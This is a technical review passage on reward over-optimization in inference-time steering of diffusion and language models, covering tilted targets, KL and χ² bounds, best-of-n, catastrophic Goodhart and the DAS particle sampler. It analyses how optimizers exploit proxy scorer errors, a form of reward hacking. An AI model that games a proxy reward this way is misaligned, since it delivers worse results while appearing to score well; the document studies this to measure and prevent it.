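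In the example, r_max − r̄ is 2.9. At β = 1, no kind of image can become more than 18 times as common as under the base model, and exploits become 17 times as common. At β = 2, the limit is 329 and the actual factor is 198. Above β ≈ 2.4, the bound no longer limits exploits, because it would allow them to make up every image.

The exponent is the tilt strength times the reward range, so the protection becomes very weak when the temperature is low or the reward varies widely. At the α = 0.01 that Kim and colleagues used for the aesthetic score, β is 100. Even if no image could score above the 8.04 of Lee and colleagues' best fine-tuned model, against 5.40 for the base model, the bound would be exp(264), more than 10^114. It still rules out images whose total probability under the base model is even smaller than exp(−264), which may include most meaningless pixel patterns. It gives no protection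 against an odd but plausible picture, such as the painterly forest without its fox.

Rejection sampling, the simplest exact method, keeps each base-model image with probability exp(β(r − r_max)). On average it needs exp(βr_max)/Z draws for every image it keeps, which is the same number that limits the protection. In the example this is 198 at β = 2 and 963 at β = 4. In *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026) apply rejection at every denoising step and conclude that this is computationally infeasible when α is low.

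A less pessimistic guarantee depends on the typical weight instead of the largest one. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) measures how much the tilted distribution differs from the base model using the χ² divergence, which is the variance of the weights w(x) under the base model. Combined with the formula from Sargood and colleagues, this shows that mean quality can't change by more than √χ² times the standard deviation of quality under the base model. In the example, the limit is 0.21 at β = 1 and 1.98 at β = 2, while the actual changes are +0.08 and −0.33.

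Another option is to give the base model more weight. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) raises the base probability to a power γ as well as tilting by the reward, so the target is proportional to b(x)^γ exp(βr(x)). With γ above 1, rare outputs need a larger reward to become common. If each of the three kinds were a single image, γ = 2 would raise the best achievable mean quality only from 5.18 to 5.19, because it also penalizes the good images, which are uncommon too.

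### What kind of error does the damage

The bound relies on the reward having a maximum. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies what happens when it has none. The paper writes the reward as quality plus an error, and the result depends on how quickly very large errors become rare. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than every exponential exp(−tx) with t > 0. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, Z = E_b[exp(βr)] is infinite for every positive β, so the tilted target does not exist.

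The KL penalty fails at the same time. Suppose a reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for every t above 1. Its mean is 1.5, and it exceeds 1,000 once in a billion draws. If a modified sampler makes this happen once in a thousand draws, the mean doubles to 3, but the KL divergence from the original is only 0.013. Making rewards above a million appear once in a million draws produces the same gain with a divergence of 0.00003. Almost every output is the same as before, so if the extra reward is all error, quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people optimize for it.

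Light-tailed errors are much less dangerous if they are independent of quality. With r = h + e, the weight exp(βr) factors into exp(βh)·exp(βe), so quality and error stay independent after tilting. Cov_π(h, r) then equals Var_π(h), which can't be negative, so average quality never falls as β increases. Some of the gain in reward still comes from error. If both are Gaussian, quality's share of the gain is Var(h) / (Var(h) + Var(e)).

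In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) call this kind of waste regressional Goodhart and note that it can't explain a fall. They think the falls in their experiments come mainly from extremal Goodhart, in which optimization moves outputs away from the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

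For an exact tilt to reduce quality, the scorer's error must depend on quality. In the three-kind example, the error is zero for ordinary and good images and 6 for exploits, which are the worst images. It isn't enough for the scorer to be right on average at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality follows a standard bell curve. The scorer is exact except when quality lies between −1 and 1, where it adds zero-mean noise with a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then come almost entirely from the noisy band, so selecting hard for reward leaves quality at 1 or below. With independent noise of the same kind, quality would have grown without limit.

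Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 random strings and 16,000 strings from the language model Llama 7B-chat to see which case applies to real reward models. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, although one test on random strings was ambiguous. They also searched for high-reward strings. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the language model's own text, but its log-probability was about −1,340. By the bound above, β would have to be at least about 700 to make that string common. They therefore suspect that when language models over-optimize rewards like these, the cause is dependence between error and quality rather than heavy tails.

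### Best-of-n selection

The simplest way to steer is to draw n images from the base model and keep the one with the highest score. This method, called best-of-n, has a known distribution, which makes it a useful comparison for the ideal tilt. Let u(x) be the fraction of the base model's images that score below x. For x to win, the other n − 1 draws must all score lower. Ignoring ties, the distribution of the winner is

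p_n(x) = n · b(x) · u(x)^(n−1) = n · b(x) · exp((n − 1) log u(x))

So best-of-n is a reward-tilted target, with log u(x) as the reward and n − 1 as the tilt strength. The covariance identity applies to it too, and the mean quality of its samples can rise and fall in the same way. Its KL divergence from the base model is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for n = 1,000.

Unlike an exact tilt, best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't matter whether an exploit scores 2 points higher or 200. Best-of-n also can't make any kind of image more than n times as common. Dandapanthula and Boffi compare the two methods using two equally probable modes whose rewards differ by R. An exact tilt picks the better mode with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βR)), while best-of-n picks it with probability 1 − 2^(−n). With five draws, best-of-n picks the better mode 97% of the time, however small R is.

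In the three-kind example, ignoring the size of the scores, as best-of-n does, helps a lot. Best-of-31 gives a mean quality of 5.84, compared with 5.18 for the best exact tilt. But the reward is still hacked at larger n. At n = 1,000, exploits make up 63% of the results and mean quality is 3.47.

The tilted target still achieves the highest mean reward for a given KL divergence here. Best-of-31 has a KL divergence of 2.07 and a mean reward of 6.02. A tilt with the same divergence, at β = 2.29, has a higher mean reward of 6.36, but its mean quality is 4.33. It gets the extra reward by producing more exploits. The tilt is optimal only for the scorer's reward, and maximizing that reward can reduce quality when the largest scores are the least trustworthy.

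Tilting can also beat best-of-n. If the scorer gives the exploits 6.1 instead of 8, best-of-n behaves as before, but the best tilt now reaches a mean quality of 5.91. The large score gap between ordinary and good images lets the tilt favor the good ones without giving exploits much of an advantage.

Soft best-of-n draws n images and picks one with probability proportional to exp(βr). It approaches best-of-n as β grows and the tilted target as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues propose another variant, best-of-Poisson, in which the number of draws is one plus a Poisson random number. At the same mean reward, its KL divergence from the base model exceeds that of the exact tilt by less than 0.007.

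That near-equality depends on converting every reward to its percentile among the base model's outputs, as Khalaf and colleagues do. The conversion doesn't affect best-of-n, but tilting by percentile gives a different target distribution from tilting by raw score. A percentile tilt can raise the best image's probability relative to the worst's by a factor of at most exp(β), so it boosts an exploit with an enormous score much less than a raw-score tilt would.

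### The rise and fall in language models

The best early measurements of the whole curve come from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI. Collecting human ratings for every setting was too expensive, so they replaced the human judge with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores are called gold rewards. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and used most of those pairs to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold reward.

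The gold reward rose and then fell with both methods. For best-of-n, with d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain followed

gain = d(a − c·d)

where a and c depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = a/(2c) and is gone at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. The researchers chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. In the reinforcement-learning runs, a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence without measurably improving the gold reward. Its effect was much like stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their settings.

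Khalaf and colleagues studied selection without training the language model. Their proxies were small reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 preferences from a larger reward model, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong. They applied the proxies to 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. In some runs, the gold reward rose and then collapsed as n increased. In others, the proxy conflicted with the gold reward from the start, so the best choice was not to steer.

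They also propose a remedy, HedgeTune, which estimates the hacking threshold from outputs with both a proxy score and a true one, then sets n or β accordingly. In a controlled test, the proxy was correct except on the 5% of answers it scored highest, where a higher score meant a worse answer. From around 50 draws onward, soft best-of-n with a tuned β earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. However, HedgeTune requires true scores, including scores for the rare outputs that cause the hacking.

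Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, come closest to testing an exact tilt. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts and weighted each answer in proportion to exp(β × proxy reward). This let them calculate the average gold reward directly, without a sampler that could introduce errors. The weights are exact only for this pool, so an exploit too rare to appear among the 8,192 answers doesn't affect the result. The gold reward model had 70 billion parameters, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion.

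Aouad and colleagues found that the highest gold reward the tilt could reach, over all the strengths they tried, grew linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. The linear fit explained 95% to 99% of the variation, and best-of-n followed the same law. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%. For a simplified model with Gaussian quality, they also prove that a steering method with KL divergence K can't raise mean quality by more than σ√(2K), where σ is the standard deviation of quality. Applying the proof to the negative of quality shows that mean quality can't fall by more than σ√(2K) either.

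### From text to images

None of the identities depends on the data being language, so they also hold for images. The numbers don't carry over to images, so finding the threshold for a given scorer requires experiments at several temperatures on the same images.

Catastrophic Goodhart in the strict sense shouldn't occur with ordinary image scorers. A finished image has a fixed number of pixels, each with finitely many possible values, so there are finitely many images, and any scorer that returns finite numbers has a maximum. CLIP-based scores that measure closeness are also bounded above by definition. The tilted target therefore exists at every β. But a bounded reward can still be hacked, as in the three-kind example, where rewards never exceed 8.

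The more realistic worry is that the reward's error depends on image quality. Because the LAION predictor ignores the prompt, it overrates attractive pictures that leave out what the user asked for. If leaving it out raises the score, a strong tilt will favor such pictures. PickScore does use the prompt, but more training data might improve it only slowly. If the law found by Aouad and colleagues also holds for image scorers, which nobody has shown, doubling PickScore's training set would raise √(log M) by less than 3%.

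*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) provides some evidence from outside language, using models that turn camera images and instructions into robot actions. As the number of candidate actions grew, selection increasingly favoured actions with overestimated scores. Soft best-of-n helped only modestly, and no single β was best for both safety and task success under every type of error.

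Combining several scorers might reduce the dependence on any one scorer's errors, if they make different mistakes. Sargood and colleagues learn a combination from a small set of true ratings and use it to steer sampling. On an image task, they report a closer match to the distribution tilted by true quality. But a combination can't supply information that all of its scorers lack. Sargood and colleagues also show that one candidate can beat another on every scorer and still be worse.

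By the covariance identity, the mean of a held-out reward changes with β at a rate equal to its covariance, under π, with the steering reward. If the held-out reward gives the exploits low scores, its mean will start to fall near the point where quality does. If it makes the same error as the steering reward, the covariance stays positive and the mean keeps rising while the images get worse. With a real sampler, a fall in the held-out mean is also ambiguous, because the sampler may have overshot a target that was itself harmless.

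## Did particle sampling avoid over-optimization on aesthetic and preference scores?

Particle sampling mostly avoided over-optimization, according to Kim and colleagues, who developed the best-known sampler, Diffusion Alignment as Sampling (DAS, ICLR 2025). On Stable Diffusion, DAS raised the target scores about as much as fine-tuning did, or more, and the held-out scores stayed level or rose. It is much less clear that DAS avoided over-optimization because it samples from π. In the same experiments, another sampler with the same target over-optimized badly, and DAS may owe part of its success to settings that kept it some way short of π.

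### How DAS moves its particles

DAS proposes, weights and resamples particles like any SMC method, but it also uses the scorer's gradient and phases the reward in gradually. Write r̂(x_t) for the plug-in estimate, here the score of the predicted clean image x̂₀. At each noise level, the particles should follow an intermediate target

π_t(x_t) ∝ p_t(x_t) · exp(λ_t · r̂(x_t) / α)

where p_t is the base model's own distribution at that noise level and λ_t is the tempering schedule. At the start, λ is 0 and the target is plain Gaussian noise. At the end, λ is 1 and the predicted clean image is the finished image itself, so the target is exactly π.

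A run starts with N images of pure noise, all with equal weight. To denoise one of them by a step, the base model would draw the next image from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ². DAS keeps the variance but shifts the mean in the direction that raises the predicted score:

new mean = μ + σ² · (λ_{t−1}/α) · ∇r̂(x_t)

Computing this gradient requires backpropagating through both the scorer and the denoising network, so the scorer must be differentiable and each step takes much more computation than an ordinary one.

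On its own, the shift would be ordinary guidance, which favours high-reward images by some uncontrolled amount. The weights correct for that. After each step, DAS multiplies a particle's weight by

[ p(x_{t−1} | x_t) / m(x_{t−1} | x_t) ] · exp( (λ_{t−1} r̂(x_{t−1}) − λ_t r̂(x_t)) / α )

where p is the base model's Gaussian and m is the shifted one. The ratio p/m reduces the weight of a particle that went where the gradient pushed it and where the base model would seldom have gone. The exponential raises the weight if the predicted score, scaled by λ, has gone up.

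Multiplying these factors along a whole run cancels nearly all the exponentials and leaves the product of the ratios times exp(r(x₀)/α). This is exactly the correction that turns the shifted proposals into samples from π. The plug-in estimates cancel out of the total, however bad they were, but bad estimates make the intermediate weights unequal and can eliminate the wrong particles.

To set the size of the shift, Kim and colleagues derive the proposal that minimizes the variance of the next weight for a given x_t, then approximate it with a Gaussian by treating r̂ as linear over one step. If r̂ were exactly linear, every image that could follow from a given particle would get the same weight, regardless of the fresh noise. The more r̂ curves within a step, the more these weights differ.

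DAS resamples only when the effective sample size falls below a threshold, and resampling makes all the weights equal again. It uses a low-variance scheme called SSP resampling, in which a particle whose expected number of copies is 2.3 gets either two or three, whereas independent draws could give it none or five. Particles are selected at random in proportion to their weight, although Kim and colleagues' conference slides summarize this as selecting the top samples. Always keeping the top particles would favour high rewards more than π does, and adding particles would not correct this.

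The standard setting is 100 denoising steps with 16 particles, so a run takes 1,600 denoising evaluations, not counting gradients. Some experiments use only 4 particles.

### Temperature and tempering

DAS has two settings with confusingly similar names. The temperature α is part of the target, and changing it changes which images π favours. Tempering is part of the route to that target. After k denoising steps, the schedule is

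λ = (1 + γ)^k − 1, up to a maximum of 1

With γ = 0.008, λ reaches 1 after about 90 of the 100 steps. With γ = 0.024, it takes about 30.

Partway through a run, the particles follow a tilt with an effective temperature of α/λ. The table shows this temperature for γ = 0.008 and α = 0.01, the value for the aesthetic score. The last column compares two noisy images that are equally probable under the base model but whose predicted scores differ by 0.1.

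| Steps completed | λ | Effective temperature | Odds in favour of the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 2.3 to 1 |
| 25 | 0.22 | 0.045 | 9 to 1 |
| 50 | 0.49 | 0.020 | 130 to 1 |
| 75 | 0.82 | 0.012 | 3,600 to 1 |
| 90 | 1 | 0.010 | 22,000 to 1 |

Without tempering, the odds would be 22,000 to 1 from the first step, when the predicted clean image is little more than a blur. One particle would get nearly all the weight because of a difference that may be meaningless, and resampling would replace the others with copies of it.

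The schedule can make a large difference with 4 or 16 particles, although with infinitely many the intermediate λ terms would cancel and it would make none. A slow schedule applies the full tilt only briefly, so in practice it can resemble a higher temperature, even though the formula for π hasn't changed.

Kim and colleagues also tried adaptive tempering, which raises λ at each step as far as possible without the effective sample size dropping below a chosen level. Their pseudocode does not force λ to reach 1 by the end. In a run that finished at λ = 0.5, tempering would have changed the target to the tilted distribution for twice the temperature.

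### What happens with few particles?

The main theorem in Kim and colleagues' paper concerns the limit as the number of particles N goes to infinity. For any bounded, continuous function f of an image, the weighted average of f over the finished particles converges to the average of f under π with probability one. A second theorem states that the error shrinks like 1/√N, with a variance that has an explicit upper bound, and that tempering never increases this bound.

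The proofs assume that the reward and the gradient of r̂ are bounded, which is reasonable for these scorers. They also assume that the noisy images stay within a bounded region. Gaussian noise violates this, but Kim and colleagues argue that cutting off its extreme tails would satisfy the assumption without noticeably changing the algorithm. The experiments also depart from the proofs by using a more complex resampling scheme and, more seriously, a small number of particles.

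The theorems give no useful guarantee for 4, 8 or 16 particles. The upper bound on the variance contains the factor exp(4R/α), where R is the range of the reward. With α = 0.01 and a range of one point, that factor exceeds 10^173. The true variance is surely far smaller. Tempering gives a smaller upper bound, but that doesn't prove it reduces the actual variance, although the experiments suggest that it helps.

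Averaging over a thousand 4-particle runs of DAS doesn't solve the problem either, because it removes the random error but keeps the bias of a 4-particle run. In the earlier example, 10% of the base model's cars are blue and the scorer gives blue cars one extra point. At α = 0.2, 94% of the cars under π are blue. Four finished cars from the base model include at least one blue car only 34% of the time, so weighting them and picking one gives a blue car at most 34% of the time, however often one repeats the procedure. The gradient in DAS would raise that share, but no theorem establishes how close it would come to 94% or whether it would overshoot.

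### The Stable Diffusion experiments

The main experiments use Stable Diffusion v1.5 with two target rewards, the aesthetic score and PickScore. The aesthetic-score prompts are animal names from the ImageNet photo dataset, and the PickScore prompts come from the dataset behind HPSv2. Kim and colleagues evaluated all methods on prompts that were not used for fine-tuning, with HPSv2 and ImageReward as held-out rewards. They measured diversity by the average LPIPS distance between pairs of images and by truncated CLIP entropy (TCE), which reflects how widely the images spread in CLIP's representation space.

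The fine-tuned baselines were DDPO, TDPO, and AlignProp with and without a KL penalty. For PickScore, they also included Diffusion-DPO, which learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected images. The other baselines were three guidance methods. DPS follows the gradient of the plug-in estimate. FreeDoM does the same but sometimes adds noise back and repeats a step. MPGD applies the gradient to the predicted clean image to keep the result closer to images the base model would make.

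With the aesthetic score as the target, the fine-tuned models generally had high target scores but low held-out scores and low diversity. The guidance methods had lower target scores but higher held-out scores and diversity. DAS had target scores similar to or better than those of the fine-tuned models, with held-out scores and diversity close to those of the guidance methods. Adding a KL penalty to AlignProp made little difference. For the prompt "crocodile", the fine-tuned models produced images with similar colours and backgrounds, while the DAS images varied more and still looked like the base model's crocodiles.

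With PickScore as the target, DAS beat the fine-tuned models on every measure. Kim and colleagues also ran it on SDXL, a larger and newer model in the same family, with 4 particles:

| Measure | SD 1.5 | SD 1.5 with DAS | SDXL | SDXL with DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore (target) | 0.220 | 0.256 | 0.225 | 0.255 |
| HPSv2 (held out) | 0.284 | 0.303 | 0.285 | 0.306 |
| ImageReward (held out) | 0.41 | 1.06 | 0.82 | 1.40 |
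| TCE diversity | 46.0 | 46.0 | 46.1 | 46.1 |
| LPIPS diversity | 0.662 | 0.647 | 0.568 | 0.608 |

The PickScore gain of 0.036 is larger than it looks, because these values are about a hundredth of the raw score. By PickScore's own formula, a gain of about 3.6 raw points means users would prefer the new image about 97% of the time. The same formula gives only 62% for Sheng and colleagues' DDPO run, described earlier. DAS therefore optimized for PickScore much harder, and both held-out rewards still rose.

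But most of the gain in ImageReward may not have required optimizing the target score, PickScore, so strongly. A version of SDXL fine-tuned with Diffusion-DPO scored 1.24 on ImageReward, achieving nearly three quarters of DAS's improvement over plain SDXL. Its PickScore was 0.23, the same as plain SDXL's after rounding, and its samples were at least as diverse as DAS's. Diffusion-DPO never maximizes a scorer's output directly, which may be why it shows no sign of over-optimization here.

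Kim and colleagues also combined two rewards, the aesthetic score and the prompt-matching CLIPScore:

w · aesthetic score + (1 − w) · 20 · CLIPScore

With w varied from 0 to 1, DAS gave better combinations of the two scores than the fine-tuned models did, including models made by interpolating between the weights of two separately trained ones. Changing w required no retraining.

One example shows that a better sampler cannot fix a fault in the reward. For the prompt "classic cars on a city street with people and a dog", DAS drew the dog consistently once the aesthetic weight was below 0.9, while the baselines sometimes left it out. This implies that DAS did not draw the dog reliably when the aesthetic score made up nearly all of the reward, as expected from a scorer that ignores the prompt. Adding CLIPScore to the reward fixed that fault.

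A further test compared DAS with best-of-n and with plain SMC, which lacks the gradient and tempering. Each method used between 1 and 128 particles, with PickScore as the target and HPSv2 held out. At equal compute, DAS did better than the other two methods on both scores. Best-of-n improved little after a point, and plain SMC improved more than best-of-n but stayed below DAS. This is good evidence that the gradient and tempering together make better use of compute. The HPSv2 results also make it unlikely that the PickScore gains came from exploiting errors that HPSv2 doesn't share.

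### Removing the tempering

In the paper's most informative experiment, Kim and colleagues compared DAS without tempering to DAS with γ = 0.008, γ = 0.024 and adaptive tempering, leaving the rest of the method unchanged. They targeted the aesthetic score, held out ImageReward, and repeated the comparison with different numbers of particles.

Without tempering, the sampler over-optimized, and its ImageReward was low even with 32 particles. With tempering, 4 or 8 particles were enough for high scores on both the aesthetic predictor and ImageReward, and all three schedules worked. Tempering also kept the partly denoised images closer to the ones the base model normally produces at the same noise level.

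This result is hard to reconcile with the simple argument that sampling avoids over-optimization because it targets π. The tempered and untempered samplers target the same π and have the same convergence guarantee. If both had been close to π, they would have produced similar images, so at least one was far from π. The scorer or the temperature alone therefore can't explain why the untempered sampler over-optimized.

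The untempered version seems more likely to have missed π, since its images strayed further from what the base model produces. But the tempered version could also have been far from π, by moving too little from the base model. At α = 0.01, π favors high scores very strongly. Suppose the aesthetic scores for one prompt followed a bell curve with a mean of 5.4 and a standard deviation of only 0.2. Tilting a bell curve raises its mean by the variance divided by α, which here is 4 points, to 9.4. Real scores would reach their limit before that, but the highest scores in Kim and colleagues' plots are only around 8. DAS may have produced good images partly because it never reached π.

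Running both versions with more particles could answer the question, because their ImageReward scores must both converge to that of π as N grows. At 32 particles, the scores were still far apart.

### Learning the reward from 1,024 scores

In many applications, the true reward takes a lot of work to measure, for example because a person has to rate each image. Researchers then use a limited number of ratings to train a substitute that is easier to compute, called a surrogate. Using a surrogate should be a severe test for over-optimization, since one trained on little data will have large errors.

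SEIKO, the method in *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024), handles this by repeatedly generating images and collecting their true scores, updating the surrogate, and fine-tuning the diffusion model on the surrogate's predictions. It adds a bonus for images the surrogate is uncertain about, so that the model explores new kinds of images, and a KL penalty to keep this exploration close to what the base model can produce.

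In the version that Kim and colleagues describe, each round maximizes

E_q[r̃ + g] − α KL(q ‖ b) − κ KL(q ‖ previous model)

where r̃ is the surrogate, g is the uncertainty bonus and κ sets the penalty for changing too much in one round. If the surrogate and bonus stopped changing, the best solutions would approach b(x)·exp((r̃ + g)/α) from round to round. DAS can sample from this same tilted target directly, so Kim and colleagues replaced SEIKO's fine-tuning step with DAS and left the rest of the loop alone.

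The experiment treated the aesthetic score as a reward that could be queried only 1,024 times. The surrogate was a small network on top of CLIP's image representation. The UCB variants estimated its uncertainty with a linear model, and the bootstrap variants used an ensemble of surrogates. DAS used 4 particles and α = 0.005.

| Measure | SEIKO-UCB | DAS-UCB | SEIKO-Bootstrap | DAS-Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
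| Aesthetic score (target) | 6.88 | 6.77 | 6.51 | 6.73 |
| HPSv2 (held out) | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| ImageReward (held out) | −0.31 | 1.25 | −1.01 | 1.27 |
| TCE diversity | 38.5 | 41.1 | 40.4 | 40.6 |
| LPIPS diversity | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.65 |

This is the clearest result in favour of DAS, because the target scores are nearly equal, so a lower target score can't explain DAS's advantage. SEIKO-UCB is 0.11 points ahead of DAS-UCB on the aesthetic score but 1.56 points behind on ImageReward. Between the bootstrap variants, DAS is better on every measure. SEIKO's images also had distorted animals. However, the table doesn't show how much the scores varied across repeated runs.

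The loop itself probably helps, because in each round it collects true scores for the images that the current tilt favours. If the surrogate overrates some kind of image, that kind soon appears in the new training data. Dandapanthula and colleagues found such scores much more useful than scores for ordinary samples from the base model. SEIKO collects them too, but if its model has lost diversity, the new images cover fewer of the surrogate's possible mistakes.

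The same approach lets DAS use rewards that have no gradient, because the surrogate has one. Kim and colleagues tried this with an image's JPEG file size and allowed 4,096 queries. The average size fell from 116 kilobytes for the base model to 84 with DDPO and 71 with DAS, mainly because the backgrounds became simpler. DAS reduced the size more, but fine-tuning with DDPO didn't clearly over-optimize, since CLIPScore was 0.26 in all three cases and DDPO and DAS had the same LPIPS diversity, 0.62.

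### Does the title's claim hold?

Kim and colleagues claim in their title to align diffusion models "without reward over-optimization", and in their abstract to do so "without compromising their general capabilities". The first claim is mostly fair for the scorers and settings they tested. How far it extends depends on what they held equal in the comparisons and how they chose the temperature.

The DAS experiments did not compare methods at equal KL divergence from the base model or at equal target reward. Matching KL would be difficult because resampling leaves DAS without a usable formula for the probability of its own output. On the aesthetic score, some fine-tuned models came close enough to DAS for a rough comparison at equal reward, and DAS did better on the held-out measures. The online test supports the same conclusion. On PickScore, DAS had the highest target score as well as the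 highest held-out scores. The fine-tuned models had not optimized PickScore as far, so over-optimization can't be the whole reason they did worse on the held-out scores.

The baselines may also have had less tuning. For FreeDoM and MPGD, Kim and colleagues kept the guidance strengths from the official code, but the developers had not chosen those strengths for these rewards. A stronger setting might remove some of the under-optimization they report for guidance. For AlignProp, they had to pick a checkpoint from before the model collapsed, and an earlier one would presumably have had a lower target score and better held-out scores.

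Kim and colleagues, by contrast, searched carefully for DAS's α. Their recipe is to try 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 with 4 particles, pick the best, and then search more finely around it. They also suggest keeping the reward gradient between a fifth of and five times the size of the usual guidance term, which still leaves a 25-fold range. *DeRaDiff*, a method for adjusting the regularization of an already fine-tuned model during sampling, also addresses the difficulty of choosing how much to regularize. The paper notes that too little regularization leads to reward hacking, and that fine-tuning a model at every setting to find the right amount takes a prohibitive amount of compute. With DAS, trying each setting takes only a few samples.

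The recipe doesn't define "best". Under exact sampling, a lower α always gives a higher mean reward, so a search on the target score alone should favour the lowest value available. The final value for PickScore was 0.0001, the lowest in the first grid, but for the aesthetic score it was 0.01. Either the sampler stopped working well at lower values of α, or something besides the target score guided the choice. If the choice was based on HPSv2, ImageReward or the look of the images, the held-out results are partly a product of the tuning. That would be a sensible way to use DAS, much like HedgeTune, which picks the tilt strength just before true quality starts to fall. But it would mean that some of the protection came from a person watching for over-optimization rather than from the sampling.

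Even the higher of these temperatures is low. On PickScore's raw scale, α = 0.0001 corresponds to about 0.01, which makes the tilt about a hundred times as strong as the one that would reproduce users' choices. If PickScore predicts that users would choose one image over another 51% of the time, π makes the first image about 55 times as likely as the second, assuming the base model produces both equally often. PickScore isn't nearly accurate enough to justify such odds. If the images remain good, either its errors at the top of the scale are fairly harmless or sampling with 16 particles falls far short of the full tilt.

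*Test-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Null-Text Embedding Optimisation* (2025) raises a different objection, that methods working directly on pixels or their compressed representation are prone to satisfy the reward with meaningless noise because those spaces have many dimensions and little structure. DAS works on the compressed representation, but noise that exploited flaws specific to PickScore should not have raised ImageReward by 0.65 points, so such noise is unlikely to explain most of the gain. This comparison would not detect errors that the scorers share. People might notice them, but Kim and colleagues checked agreement with human preferences by displaying sample images and did not collect ratings.

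## Why can a sampler over-optimize when its target would not?

DAS without tempering over-optimized even though it had the same target as DAS with tempering, so the sampler can cause the problem. Dandapanthula and Boffi explain one way this happens. Guided samplers follow an estimated gradient, and the usual estimate can pull images much too close to the highest reward, even when the reward has no flaw and the base model is a single bell curve. The estimate is also poor at moving images from one mode to another. A sampler can therefore concentrate images too tightly within each mode and still leave too many in the wrong mode.

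### Exact guidance and the usual estimate

Dandapanthula and Boffi work with flow models, close relatives of diffusion models that include FLUX.1. Time t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished image X, and a partly denoised image x_t is the mixture (1 − t)·noise + t·X. The network supplies a velocity b_t(x), and following it from a random starting point gives an image with no further randomness along the way. To sample from π instead, one changes the velocity to

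b_t(x) + ((1 − t)/t) · ∇ log h_t(x), where h_t(x) = E[ exp(βr(X)) | x_t = x ]

h_t is the Doob h-function, and its logarithm is β times the soft value. The factor (1 − t)/t comes from the memoryless noise schedule that Adjoint Matching also uses. If h_t is exact, the finished images follow π.

Like the soft value, h_t averages over every image that x_t could still become, so samplers have to estimate it. The plug-in estimate here draws k of those images and averages exp(βr) over them. These k draws are all predictions for one image being generated, whereas each particle in SMC is a separate image. *GLASS Flows* (Holderrieth, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives an efficient way to draw the predictions. The method starts an inner flow from fresh noise for each one. At every inner step, x_t and the inner flow's current state are two noisy views of the same unknown image. A weighted average of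 the two carries all their information about that image, so the pretrained network can denoise the average without retraining.

Each prediction still takes several runs of the network, so k is usually small. With k = 1, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, and the sampler follows β times the reward gradient of one predicted image. On average, this is the gradient of βE[r(X) | x_t], whereas exact guidance is the gradient of log E[exp(βr(X)) | x_t]. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steepest Guidance* that the logarithm of an expectation makes any estimate from finitely many samples biased. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that taking smaller steps averages out the random errors but doesn't remove the bias, so the sampler converges to a wrong flow that depends on k.

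### A single bell curve

Suppose the base distribution is a Gaussian with mean μ and variance v in every direction, and the reward is r(x) = −‖x − a‖², which is highest at the point a. The results depend only on s = βv, the tilt strength times the base variance. In terms of s, the earlier formulas for tilting a Gaussian peak become

variance = v / (1 + 2s)

fraction of the way from μ to a covered by the mean = 2s / (1 + 2s)

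One-sample guidance also produces a Gaussian, but with

variance = v · exp(−2s)

fraction covered by the mean = √(πs) · exp(−s) · erfi(√s)

where erfi is the imaginary error function, a standard function available in most numerical software.

| s | Variance kept: exact tilt | Variance kept: one-sample guidance | Distance covered: exact tilt | Distance covered: one-sample guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
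| 0.1 | 83% | 82% | 17% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 37% | 50% | 72% |
| 1 | 33% | 14% | 67% | 108% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 5% | 75% | 123% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.2% | 86% | 126% |

For a weak tilt, the estimate is nearly exact. At s = 1, the samples' mean has already passed the reward's maximum, and their variance is less than half what it should be. Their average reward is still higher than under the exact tilt, so comparing samplers by reward alone would favour the wrong one. This example has no measure of true quality. With a real scorer, though, a sampler that overshoots π in this way produces more of the highest-scoring images than π would, and some of those may be exploits.

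Lowering β doesn't fix the estimate. To keep 33% of the variance, the correct amount at s = 1, one would have to reduce s to 0.55, and the mean would then move 77% of the distance instead of 67%.

For this reward, scoring the posterior mean, as DPS and DAS do, gives the same average guidance as scoring one random prediction, so the formulas also describe posterior-mean guidance, provided the sampler is deterministic. Flow map reward guidance instead scores the one image that the unguided flow would reach from x_t. With v = 1 and β = 1, its mean covers 96% of the distance and never passes a, but it keeps only 0.2% of the variance.

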